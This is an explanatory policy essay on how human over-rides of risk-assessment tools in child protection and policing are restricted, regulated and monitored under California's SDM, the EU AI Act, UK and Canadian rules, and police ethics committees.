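Child protection tools tend to restrict who can over-ride and by how much, rather than set a maximum over-ride rate. California's caseworkers use a set of tools called Structured Decision Making, or SDM. After adding up a family's risk score, they consider whether there is a reason to over-ride it. Manuals for these tools have generally let workers raise the risk level by one step at the first assessment but not lower it. At a reassessment, when workers know the family better, they can usually move it one step up or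 down.

This is sensible when information is limited, since a worker who has met a family once may easily mistake good manners for safety. But it means that the downward over-ride rate at the first assessment will be zero, as it was for the Spanish police, so a committee should calculate the rate only for reassessments. In Allegheny County, the safeguard was a supervisor's approval.

None of these restrictions is evidence of what the over-ride rate should be. A one-step limit prevents the most extreme changes, but a worker could still change every score by one step.

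### The EU's AI Act

Many tools that police use to assess a person's risk of reoffending or of becoming a victim of crime count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design these tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a tool's limits, stay alert to automation bias and, where appropriate, disregard, over-ride or reverse its output.

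Article 26 requires agencies that use the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the tool works. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a change to the law has postponed them until 2 December 2027.

The Act therefore protects the practitioner's power to over-ride, but does not require an agency to count over-rides or report their direction. An agency could formally comply even if its officers never used the power. Article 14 may also be hard to reconcile with Spain's ban on lowering a woman's risk level. The ministry might answer that lowering it would not be "appropriate", and the wording leaves some room for that argument.

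The Act's record-keeping rules help a little. High-risk tools must log events automatically, and agencies must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. But the logs do not have to include the officer's decision, and six months is too short to show whether a person reoffended within a year. A committee would therefore need the police force to keep a separate record of over-rides for longer.

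### Britain and Canada

The AI Act does not bind British police forces, but UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without "meaningful human involvement". Parliament wrote this test into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An officer who approves every score without opening the file is probably not meaningfully involved. The law does not require a force to count over-rides to show that its officers are.

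The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, recommends analysing how often and why human reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. In the same guidance, which predates the 2025 Act, it warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed the cases, their decisions may legally count as fully automated. A force with a very low over-ride rate therefore has a legal reason to find out why.

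But this is advice about monitoring, and it does not set a minimum over-ride rate. A minimum would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by changing a few ratings at random. A force could give better evidence of meaningful involvement by testing whether its officers notice wrong scores.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

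The questionnaire asks whether staff can over-ride the system and whether the department logs over-rides. A "yes" earns points towards a lower impact score, so a department has some incentive to keep a log, but the directive does not require it to calculate an over-ride rate or separate upward from downward over-rides. The directive applies to federal systems developed or bought since April 2020, which seems to leave out the much older scale that assigns prisoners to security levels. The pressure to monitor over-rides of that scale came from the Auditor General.

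### What a police ethics committee can demand

A bank supervisor can inspect a bank's records and withdraw the bank's permission to use a model. The Information Commissioner can legally compel a police force to provide information. A police data ethics committee can usually only ask for information, because no law obliges a force to have such a committee or to give it records.

The best-known British example is in the West Midlands, where the police and the elected police and crime commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019. Its independent members review proposals from the force's data scientists and can recommend that a project go ahead, change or stop, but the chief constable makes the final decision. The committee publishes papers and minutes, so the public can see its advice.

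Such advice can still matter. In 2020 the West Midlands committee refused to support a tool for predicting serious gun and knife violence after the developers discovered a coding error and found that the tool was much less accurate than they had believed. The committee's objection counted even without legal powers, because a force that asks for independent advice and then publicly ignores it will have to explain why.

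However, a committee that mainly reviews proposals does its work before there are any over-rides to examine. It may see the tool's design, its accuracy on old data and the developers' plans for training officers, but not how officers use the scores, unless the force reports figures after the tool has been running for a while. The committee could make its support conditional on receiving, for example, the number of eligible cases, the over-rides in each direction and the reason codes every three months.

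The force can supply those totals without naming anyone. Giving the committee individual files is harder, because they contain sensitive details about suspects and victims that members may lack the security clearance to see. The force could remove the names, or ask cleared officers from another force to review the files and report to the committee.

There is no well-known case of a British police ethics committee publishing over-ride figures. Kent and colleagues recommended in 2026 that committees monitor over-rides, which suggests that few were already doing so. Anyone, including a member of a force's own ethics committee, can ask a British force for its over-ride totals under the Freedom of Information Act, but the force can supply them only if it stored the tool's original band as well as the officer's.
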